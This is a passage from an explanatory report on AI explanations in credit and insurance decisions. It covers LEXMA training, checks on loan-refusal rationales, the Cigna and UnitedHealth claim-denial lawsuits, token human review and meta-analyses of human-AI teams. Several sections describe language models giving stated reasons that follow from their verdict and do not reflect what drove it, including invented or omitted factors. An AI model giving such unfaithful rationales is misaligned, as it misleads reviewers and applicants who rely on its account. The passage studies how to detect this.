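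Training has three stages. In the first, the model imitates example answers from a stronger language model to learn to write its reasoning, an explanation and a decision, in that order. In the second, the researchers reward correct decisions. They store what the model learns in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leave the original model unchanged. In the third, they freeze this adapter and train another one for tone, using simple rules that score how readable and polite the explanation is. Loan officers get text written with only the first adapter, and applicants get text written with both.

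The last two stages use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a high reward. The particular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same case. In its standard form, attempt *i* with reward *R*ᵢ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where *R̄* is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an application that the lender refused, and a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If six attempts refuse, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training makes the text of the six more likely and the text of the two less likely.

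The method takes less work because nobody has to grade the explanations. Cheng and colleagues apply the reward to the whole text of an attempt, so the model should learn to mention facts that tend to go with correct decisions. But an attempt that refuses for the right reasons gets no more reward than one that refuses for irrelevant reasons. The reward encourages explanations that are useful for deciding, but it doesn't directly test whether they are faithful.

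The results use the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positive cases that it finds.

| Model | Explaining to loan officers | Explaining to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.771 |
| Qwen after training | 0.897 | 0.893 |

An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of approvals in the data. If approval counts as the positive answer, a model that approves every application scores 0.67 when lenders approved half of them, and 0.89 when they approved four fifths. The gain over the same model before training on lenders' decisions is more informative than the score alone. The gain over GPT-5 is less surprising than it looks, because GPT-5 did not have that training.

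Telling a model to write for a different reader can change its decisions, which is a problem the researchers wanted to solve. GPT-5's two scores, for example, differ by 0.04. After training, the two versions of Qwen score almost the same, which is encouraging, but two versions can have equal scores and still disagree about individual applicants. A lender could avoid this risk by making the decision once and using the tone adapter only to reword it.

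Loan professionals rated the trained model's explanations above the untrained model's for relevance to risk and for fit with the decision. Consumers found them clearer, fairer and easier to act on. Such ratings are not enough, because the contest shows that a convincing explanation can also lead people to accept a wrong decision. A decision also counts as "correct" here if it matches the lender's, so the model can learn the lender's past mistakes and justify them.

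The trained model approached but did not match the accuracy of boosted trees such as XGBoost. For applications that fit into a table, a lender could therefore use the trees, compute SHAP values, and have a language model put them into words. The lender would get slightly better decisions and a text it can check. The case for LEXMA is stronger where important facts appear only in documents.

### Do the stated reasons match what drove the answer?

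A model's stated reasons can follow from its verdict instead of leading to it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested this with literature. Fourteen language models judged which of two versions of a story better matched a given style, and explained why. The researchers then swapped the labels naming each version's author and asked again. This gave 5,846 pairs of rationales, each pair written by one model about the same two texts.

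In some pairs, the model praised a feature under one label and criticized the same feature under the other. The feature had not changed, so it cannot explain the difference in assessment. Someone who read only one of the two rationales would probably find it sensible. A lender could run the same test by swapping the applicant's gender or nationality and looking for facts that, for example, count in a man's favor but against a woman.

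Readers also struggle to tell which reasons mattered when they can see a model's reasoning step by step. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) showed people a chain of reasoning with one step marked and asked which of four earlier steps, if removed, would change it. Exactly one would, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The paper argues that people's understanding of how the text led to the answer differs from how the answer was produced. An auditor who finds a model's written reasoning logical has therefore not established how the model reached its decision.

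These tests used literary style and reasoning puzzles, so rationales may match decisions more or less often in lending. A company can measure this on its own cases. It changes one input in many applications and counts how many of the original rationales named that input when the decision reversed. If changing the debt reverses 40 of 500 decisions, and 30 of those 40 rationales mentioned debt, the rationales named a decisive input 75% of the time. If changing the postcode reverses 12 decisions and none of those 12 rationales mentioned it, the rationales omit an input that the model uses.

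### Checking a rationale for a loan refusal

American bank supervisors left generative AI out of their guidance on models, so each bank has to choose its own checks on written rationales. The simplest check compares the rationale with the attributions and the applicant's record.

In this invented example, a conventional model gives an applicant a default risk of 34%, against 12% for the reference applicant. SHAP divides the difference of 22 points as follows: card balance at 85% of the limit, +11; one missed payment, +8; size of the loan, +4; seven months in her job, +2; twelve years of credit history, −3. A language model then writes:

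> We recommend refusal. The applicant has been in her job for only seven months, which suggests an unstable income. She uses 85% of her card limit and recently missed two payments. Her long credit history does not outweigh these risks.

| Claim in the text | Attribution or record | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Only seven months in her job | +2 points | True, but the smallest of the four risk-raising factors comes first |
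| Unstable income | No such input | The language model added this |
| Uses 85% of her card limit | +11 points | True, and should come first |
| Missed two payments | The record shows one | False |
| Long credit history does not outweigh the risks | −3 points | Correct direction |
| Nothing about the size of the loan | +4 points | The text omits the third-largest factor |

A reviewer who knew that the applicant had only moved within the same group of companies might override the refusal, because the text presents her job as the main problem, although it added only 2 of the 22 points. If the language model has to label each sentence with the input it describes, software can catch the wrong number of payments, the wrong order and the omission. The remark about unstable income is harder to catch because it sounds like an explanation of a real input. A bank can forbid such interpretations or write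 them itself in advance, one for each input.

A second check requires the model to cite a source for every fact, such as the line in the account statement that shows the missed payment. The reviewer can look at the cited passage and see whether the claim is true, as with the marked spot on a circuit board. But a correct citation doesn't show that the fact influenced the decision, and a rationale may omit the real reason even when all its facts are true and well sourced.

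If a language model made the decision itself, the bank has no attributions and has to change inputs instead. Suppose it had written the same text about the same applicant. Because its answers vary from run to run, the bank runs each version of the application 20 times:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Seven years in her job instead of seven months | 17 |
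| Card balance at 30% of the limit instead of 85% | 5 |

Job tenure, the first reason in the text, barely affects the decision, while the card balance affects it a great deal. If the text still cites short job tenure after the tenure in the record is changed to seven years, the model has ignored the record. If the model refuses her just as firmly for another reason, the bank should suspect that it generates reasons to fit its decision. This is not proof, because an applicant can have several problems that each justify refusal.

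Running the model 60 times for every application would be expensive, so a bank would probably do this for a sample of applications and before each change of model. Comparing the text with the attributions takes little computing, so the bank can do it for every application. When a text fails this comparison, the reviewer can be shown the plain list of factors instead.

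## Insurance claims refused after seconds of human review

In most of the experiments described so far, reviewers examined each case before deciding, but in everyday work they may not. In March 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna calls this figure inaccurate. Cigna's system, PxDx, was simpler than any model in the earlier sections, and its rule was easy to read. The dispute is about whether the doctors who signed the refusals reviewed anything.

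### How PxDx refused a claim

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it accepts as grounds for each of about 50 inexpensive tests and treatments. After treating a patient, a doctor bills Cigna with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, and software checks whether that combination is on the list. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, who is a doctor employed by Cigna, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

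Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. One said it took ten seconds to submit 50. Internal scorecards listed how many PxDx cases each medical director handled per month, and former Cigna doctors said these were counts of refusals. If so, one director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Doing nothing else for eight hours on each of about 40 working days, that director would have had 9.5 seconds per claim, too little to read many files even if the average of 1.2 seconds is wrong.

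One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting a deficiency usually requires a test. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The software had applied its rule correctly, but nobody had been required to open the medical record, which contained the evidence that justified the test.

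Cigna's own estimates suggest a financial reason for the quick reviews. In 2014, the company considered adding a nerve test to the list and expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year, saving about $2.4 million, or $135 per refused claim. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, reviewed by a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had previously just paid the nerve test claims, and at that price it would have lost money by reviewing them properly.

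### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna answers that its software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and that refusals through PxDx make up less than 1% of all its claims. It describes the system as "simple sorting technology" without algorithms or AI. Patients have already had the treatment. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused claim, and the doctor can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna adds that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse.

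These points mean the harm was limited, but they are not evidence that anyone reviewed the refusals. A 94% payment rate is also consistent with the reported numbers, since 300,000 refusals would be 6% of 5 million claims.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarizes its case, Cigna says its medical directors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Cigna's summary does not mention the patient's medical record. A doctor who sees only those codes can confirm that they don't match, but is unlikely to discover that the test was necessary. The German savings bank's advisers had the same problem.

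Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. The health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Drozd found that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. The ruling does not establish that Cigna broke the law, because at this stage a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible.

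In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. By August 2026, the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on October 30 the patients asked the court to treat the case as a class action for 3 million people. Under the schedule both sides proposed in August, Cigna would respond in January 2027 and the patients would reply in March.

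### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days.

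The patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that question for later. The claims that survive are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because the insurer stated in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

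In the same order, the court cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase alone does not show that the tool caused it or that the additional refusals were wrong.

The "90% error rate" that news stories often give for the tool comes from the complaint. According to the newsletter, the patients allege that about 90% of refusals were reversed on appeal and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, leaving 99,800 refusals unexamined. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. A company also cannot treat a low appeal rate as evidence that its decisions are right. Cigna expected only 5% of people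 to appeal a PxDx refusal.

The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the tool's purpose, its internal AI Review Board's work, and the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommend care, but not the source code or data. This makes sense in a dispute about who decided, because the instructions and incentives given to staff bear on that question more directly than the model's calculations do. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets December 31, 2026 as the deadline for requesting a class action and gives a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense more than a year after the deadline for doing so, according to the patients' lawyers in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

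### What a reviewer needs to change the outcome

A reviewer corrects a wrong refusal only if she examines the case, recognizes the error and then acts on it. If *r* is the share of wrong refusals she examines, *d* the share of those in which she recognizes the error, and *a* the share of recognized errors she reverses, then

$$\text{share of wrong refusals corrected} = r \times d \times a$$

Suppose a reviewer examines half of the cases, recognizes 80% of the errors in them and reverses 60% of those errors. She corrects 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24% of the wrong refusals. If her employer gives her enough time to examine every case and the other two rates stay the same, this rises to 48%.

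Time mainly determines *r*. The file matters most for *d*, because it contains facts that the software did not use. An explanation layer can also raise *d* by directing her to the right page, but it cannot compensate if she has no time to open the file. The last share, *a*, depends on whether she has authority to pay the claim herself and whether disagreeing has any downside for her.

A company can penalize staff for disagreeing with a tool without mentioning disagreement. Cigna's scorecards showed medical directors how many cases they had cleared, so a doctor who stopped to read would fall behind. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a more direct penalty at naviHealth, where internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the description is accurate,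 staff were allowed to depart from the projection but could seldom do so without risking discipline.

### How many doctors it would take

The number of reviewers a company needs is the number of cases per day multiplied by the minutes per case, divided by the minutes each reviewer has per day. Cigna refused 300,000 claims in about 40 working days, or about 7,500 a day. The table is based on the assumption that a doctor can review claims for six hours a day.

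| Time per claim | Claims one doctor can review per day | Doctors needed for 7,500 claims | Share that ten doctors can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 36 | 209 | 4.8% |
| 5 minutes | 72 | 105 | 9.6% |
| 2 minutes | 180 | 42 | 24% |
| 1.2 seconds | 18,000 | 1 | 100% |

A company can do this calculation before it introduces a system. If it plans for ten doctors to handle 7,500 refusals a day, it can already tell that the doctors will not read most of the files, even if its policy requires them to.

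The insurer could then pay the cheapest claims, as Cigna did with the nerve test before 2014. It could also ask the treating doctor for a missing diagnosis instead of refusing the claim and waiting for her to resubmit it. Either option would be better than asking the medical directors to sign faster, because they would have fewer cases and could read them.

### Laws that require a doctor to decide

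When the patients sued, California already required a doctor to decide on medical necessity. The patients argue that section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code reserves these decisions for licensed physicians. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds rules for software. An insurer's tool may not refuse care as medically unnecessary; a licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. The tool must also consider the patient's own history instead of relying only on group data.

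The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system only matches codes. But the law sets no minimum time per case. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds has arguably not made a decision, but a court would still have to rule on that. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

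Since 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a physician or other suitable professional review any refusal on medical grounds. In April 2025, the insurance broker NFP reported that several other states were considering laws on AI in coverage decisions. The European duty of human oversight also requires trained reviewers with authority, but it does not set a minimum review time.

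### Supervisors' doubts about human-in-the-loop

Some financial supervisors doubt that a person in the loop is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think retaining overall accountability is more important.

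PxDx illustrates one argument for that view. A doctor whose name is on 121,000 refusals is responsible on paper for decisions she had no time to make, while the people who chose the list and the staffing are less visible. A single executive who had to answer for the share of refusals that were wrong would have a reason to measure it. The company could openly let software decide and have its doctors examine appeals and a random sample of decisions, which might catch more errors than having them sign every claim. SB 1120 bars California insurers from doing this for refusals on medical grounds.

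The case for keeping reviewers is that some of them correct errors. The Asian microloan assessors and the Siemens factory workers both improved on the AI when they had the right information. A random sample can show that 3% of refusals are wrong, but it doesn't help patients outside the sample whose claims were wrongly refused. An accountable executive also needs people who can disagree with the model, because their overrides are one of the few ways to learn what it misses. Accountability therefore complements review more than it replaces it, and a company that cannot staff the review should at least stop counting it as a control.

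### Figures that reveal token review

Token review means that a person signs decisions without examining them. A company can look for it in its logs, starting with the time spent on each case. The average is a poor guide, so it helps to look at the whole distribution of times. If doctors spend 0.2 seconds on each of 99 claims and 100 seconds on the hundredth, the average is 1.2 seconds, although one claim got some attention. Long times can mislead too, because a reviewer may leave a case open during lunch or wait out a minimum time without reading. It therefore also helps to log whether the reviewer opened the file.

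The override rate seems closer to what a company wants to know. A rate near zero is suspicious but not conclusive, since the model may be good. A higher rate also proves little. In an invented example, two reviewers each receive 1,000 recommended refusals, of which 100 are wrong. The first reads carefully, and the second overrides at random to look independent.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
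|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 50 | 5 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 0 | 45 |
| Errors caught in 20 seeded cases | About 10 | About 1 |

A company can use seeded cases to test whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations. It inserts cases with known answers into the normal queue, including some with wrong recommendations, and counts how many errors each reviewer catches. For an insurer, refusals that an independent doctor later reversed are a good source. The company also has to include correct refusals, or a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

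This test has weaknesses. With only 20 cases, a reviewer who catches 10 errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. Reviewers may recognize seeded cases, for example by an old date, and take more care with them. A company may also choose errors that are easier to spot than those in its real claims, especially if it draws them from successful appeals. It will then overestimate how many wrong refusals its reviewers catch.

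## Pooled experiments, and how to test an explanation layer before use

The experiments in the earlier sections gave conflicting results on whether explanations improve decisions, and each covered one task and one group of people. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect and what it depends on. On average, explanations have not clearly helped people and AI make better decisions together, so a lender has to test its own explanations to know whether they work.

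### What 106 experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and both together. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers divided each difference by the spread of the scores:

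$$g = \frac{\text{mean score together} - \text{mean score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

The effect sizes also include a small correction for experiments with few participants. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On a task where scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, AI would raise people's scores by 6.4 points, but the pair would still score 2.3 points below the better of the two alone.

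When people were better than the AI at the task, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled papers shows both patterns with the same screen and an AI that scored 73% on both tasks. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A lender whose model predicts defaults better than its loan officers do should therefore expect the officers to make the results worse, unless they have information the model lacks.

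About 172 of the 370 results came from people who saw explanations. Neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the analysis mostly compares separate experiments, whose tasks and participants also differ. An average effect can also be near zero because explanations help with some tasks, such as inspecting circuit boards, and do harm in others.

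The pool resembles a bank's review band in some ways. About 85% of the results come from decisions between fixed options, and about 10% from tasks in which people create something, such as a text. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The participants included doctors, students and crowd workers, and participant type made no significant difference.

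In October 2026, the same researchers reported on newer, generative AI systems (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read experiments, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people did better with the AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

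In this newer pool, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. As in the 100 loan cases in the first section, this may only mean that people accepted more advice from an AI that outperformed them. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the newer pool provides little evidence about conventional credit scores.

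### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments in the 2024 pool gave people no chance to learn. In a typical experiment, participants judged 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. The researchers compared results with and without feedback, again measuring the human–AI pair against whichever of the two did better alone.

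| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only results with explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

In the results without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. The fraud analysts asked for similar information about how the highlighted inputs had related to past decisions.

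The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 results combine explanations with feedback, and their interval includes zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways.

Lenders also find it harder to give feedback than researchers do. A default may come two years after the decision, and the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Loan officers could instead practice on old loans with known outcomes. They would need many, since a forecast can be checked only across many cases.

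### Giving up a right answer

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 200 people that counted how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing an AI's advice. Each participant judged whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, once before seeing the advice and once after. About half of the participants also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered its input data so that it was right on only half of the cars.

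On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The advice therefore lowered their scores by about 0.4 correct answers out of 12, which is unsurprising given how poor the AI was.

The effect of the explanations is much less certain. The correlations in the paper imply about 1.14 switches from right to wrong with explanations and 0.85 without. With 200 participants, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time.

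Matschak and colleagues base their case on an indirect effect of explanations. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Participants who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more switches from right to wrong. With these beliefs held constant, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer such switches. The researchers conclude that explanations can encourage and discourage these switches at the same time.

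However, participants answered the questions about transparency, competence and responsibility after judging all the cars. Those who had often followed the AI may have called it competent to justify doing so. Overall, perceived transparency was related almost equally to good and bad switches (0.174 and 0.173), which suggests that participants who found the AI more transparent followed it more, whether or not they were right to.

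### Experts who overrate their own ability

Explanations can also change what people think of their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which professionals chose, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. They did not see the AI's prediction before choosing. Half of them first saw a global explanation, a set of curves showing how each input generally affected the AI's predictions.

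In one experiment, 149 German real estate agents estimated the listing prices of apartments. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimates agents expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share they got right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Cases delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error of the agents and AI together | €335,426 | €183,929 |

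The explanation made the agents less overconfident, and they delegated more of the apartments they would have judged badly, but it did not make them measurably better at estimating prices. The AI alone had an average error of only €113,524, so the agents would still have done better to delegate everything.

In the other experiment, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay personal loans. The explanation raised the share of correct predictions from 63.2% to 66.0%. Confidence fell more on loans that people usually get wrong (6.5 percentage points) than on loans they usually get right (3.6 points).

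These effects appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participant's own. But at the European employment service, reasons that contradicted a counselor's beliefs led to worse decisions. Timing may explain the difference. The counselors encountered the contradiction during a case, while the professionals here encountered it before they started and could then hand over the cases they felt unsure about. The approach also depends on a good model, because experts could lose confidence in correct judgments if the curves reflected accidental patterns in the data.

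### Judging first, waiting, and stated uncertainty

One way to discourage reviewers from following a model too readily is to have them record a decision before they see its answer. Psychologists call this technique a cognitive forcing function. Matschak and colleagues recommend it but did not test it against another design. All their participants made a first judgment and still abandoned about one right answer each, so making a first judgment is not enough protection by itself.

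Judging a case before seeing the model's score takes longer, but the added time need not be large. The fraud analysts spent about 44 seconds on a transaction with the data alone and 38 seconds with the score as well. Suppose an analyst judges first, disagrees with the model on 35% of cases, and spends another 15 seconds on each of those. The average is then 44 + 0.35 × 15, or about 49 seconds, which is 30% more than when the score is shown from the start. The company also gets a record of what its reviewers think without the model, which it needs to measure overreliance. However, reviewers in a hurry may enter careless first answers, which would make the record unreliable.

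A system can also delay the explanation or show it only on request. A delay of 10 seconds on each of 40 files adds less than seven minutes to a reviewer's day. An explanation on request takes time only when someone opens it, but people may avoid one that would complicate a profitable decision, as participants did in the experiment on willful ignorance. Vaccaro and colleagues did not record when people saw the advice, so their averages cannot show whether either design works.

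Stating the model's uncertainty adds the least work, since the reviewer reads only one more number. It made no significant difference across the 2024 pool, and the experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, described in the section on written rationales, did not establish whether it works better than a fluent explanation. The number can help only if it matches how often the model is right.

A more radical change is to assign people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Only three experiments in the 2024 pool did this, too few for a firm result. In the 2026 pool, dividing the work was associated with better results, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. A bank could have the model estimate the risk while the loan officer checks documents and asks the applicant about gaps, instead of having both judge the whole file.

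Reviewers may dislike designs that make them work harder, so a company should ask them what they think of a design. But it should not choose a design based on their preferences alone, as the meal experiment in the first section showed.

### How much an explanation could add, and how much it did

Before testing an explanation on reviewers, a lender can calculate whether there is anything for it to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, do this with an imaginary ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of facts leads to each outcome. The best average payoff such a person could get from the files is

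$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid x\bigr]\Bigr]$$

For each file *x*, the ideal decision-maker picks the action *a*, such as approval, with the highest expected payoff *u*, given how likely each outcome *s* is. *R* is the average over all files. Guo and colleagues use it to define three values:

- The theoretic value is the ideal payoff with the files minus the best payoff without looking at any file. No explanation can be worth more than this to a sensible decision-maker.
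- The human-complementary value is the ideal payoff with the files minus the best payoff someone could get from knowing only the reviewers' unaided decisions. It measures what the reviewers still miss.
- The behavioral value is the reviewers' actual payoff with the explanation minus their actual payoff without it.

Suppose a lender takes 100 old applications from its review band, in which 86 applicants repaid and 14 defaulted. Approving a defaulter costs 9,000 euros, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1,500.

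| Who decides | Defaulters approved | Good applicants refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who approves everyone without looking | 14 | 0 | €126,000 |
| Reviewers with the file and the score | 6 | 25 | €91,500 |
| Reviewers with the file, the score and an explanation | 6 | 18 | €81,000 |
| Ideal decision-maker with the file | 4 | 16 | €60,000 |

Without files, the best policy is to approve everyone, which would cost 126,000 euros, compared with 129,000 for refusing everyone. The theoretic value is therefore 126,000 − 60,000 = 66,000 euros. The reviewers already capture much of that without an explanation, so the human-complementary value is 91,500 − 60,000 = 31,500 euros. The behavioral value is 91,500 − 81,000 = 10,500 euros, a third of the human-complementary value.

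The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the explanation. Software computes the explanation from the file and the model's output, so it contains no new information about the applicant. It can help only people who overlook or misread something in the file.

Guo and colleagues also calculate how much the explanation reveals by itself. Suppose it gives short job tenure as the main reason for 13 of the 33 applicants whom the reviewers refused, and only one of those 13 defaulted. Someone who saw only the reviewers' decisions and these reasons should approve all 13. That saves 1,500 euros on each of the 12 good applicants, or 18,000 euros, and costs 9,000 euros for the one defaulter, a net gain of 9,000 euros. The reviewers in the table gained more, because they approved seven more good applicants and no additional defaulters. They must have used the file to work out which short tenures were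 harmless.

Fok and Weld claim that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can also help by directing people to useful information elsewhere, which fits the microloan assessors' results.

The calculation can set the ceiling too high when there are many inputs, because nearly every file is then unique and an "ideal" decision-maker who has memorized the outcomes will look perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar files and testing on files they held back. The calculation can also set the ceiling too low, because reviewers may know things that are not in the data. To check for this, the lender can add the reviewers' decisions to the model's inputs and see whether predictions improve.

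Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, on fake hotel reviews, people were poor judges on their own, and highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have come from LIME's choice of words. In the other, the product-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the explanations contained almost nothing that people had not already used, and their effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. The calculation would have predicted this before the experiment. Guo and colleagues therefore advise running a pilot without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what people miss.

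### A test plan for a lender

The lender in the example can start with such a pilot. Its reviewers lose 315 euros per application compared with the ideal, so a full test makes sense. If they lost only a few euros, the lender could stop after the pilot. The full test uses old applications from the review band whose outcomes are known, so it affects no customers. The lender knows outcomes only for people it approved, so the results may not hold for those it used to refuse.

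The test has four arms:

| What reviewers see | Who | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| File only | 30 reviewers | Measuring what the score adds |
| File, score and the model's error rate at that score | The same 30 | Main comparison for the explanation |
| The same, with the explanation | The same 30 | Measuring what the explanation adds |
| The same, with randomly chosen reasons | 10 other reviewers | Checking whether any list would do as well |

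The 30 reviewers work through their three arms in random order, whereas the fraud experiments used a fixed order. Separate reviewers get the random reasons, because people who have seen nonsense may stop reading real explanations. Each application appears once in every arm, always with a different reviewer, so no arm gets harder files than another. Everyone first practices on 50 old loans and learns how each one turned out. The lender can calculate the model's own results without any reviewers.

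**Cost-weighted outcome.** The main result is the average cost of wrong decisions per application, counting 9,000 euros for each approved defaulter and 1,500 euros for each refused good applicant. Accuracy would be misleading. In the table above, approving everyone is right on 86 of 100 applications, compared with 69 for the reviewers with the score, but it costs 34,500 euros more.

**Sample size.** Suppose the lender wants to detect a saving of 100 euros per application. The number of applications it needs is

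$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the saving, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in cost when reviewers in two arms decide the same application. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of this size. If the two arms reach different decisions on 4 defaulters and 20 good applicants in every 100, *s*² is about 0.04 × 9,000² + 0.20 × 1,500² = 3.69 million, and *n* is about 2,900. With different applications in each arm, the lender would need about 7,200 per arm.

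The formula treats every decision as independent. If explanations help some reviewers but not others, the lender needs more reviewers, and adding files will not make up for having too few.

**Seeded model errors.** To measure overreliance, the lender adds 290 applications with model errors that a careful reader can find. In some, the model's data include a missed payment that the account statement contradicts. In others, a letter in the file explains a gap in income. The added applications make up one file in eleven, so the model still seems about as reliable as usual. The lender analyzes them separately. With 290 per arm, it has a good chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 38% in the share of errors that reviewers correct, if explanations cause one.

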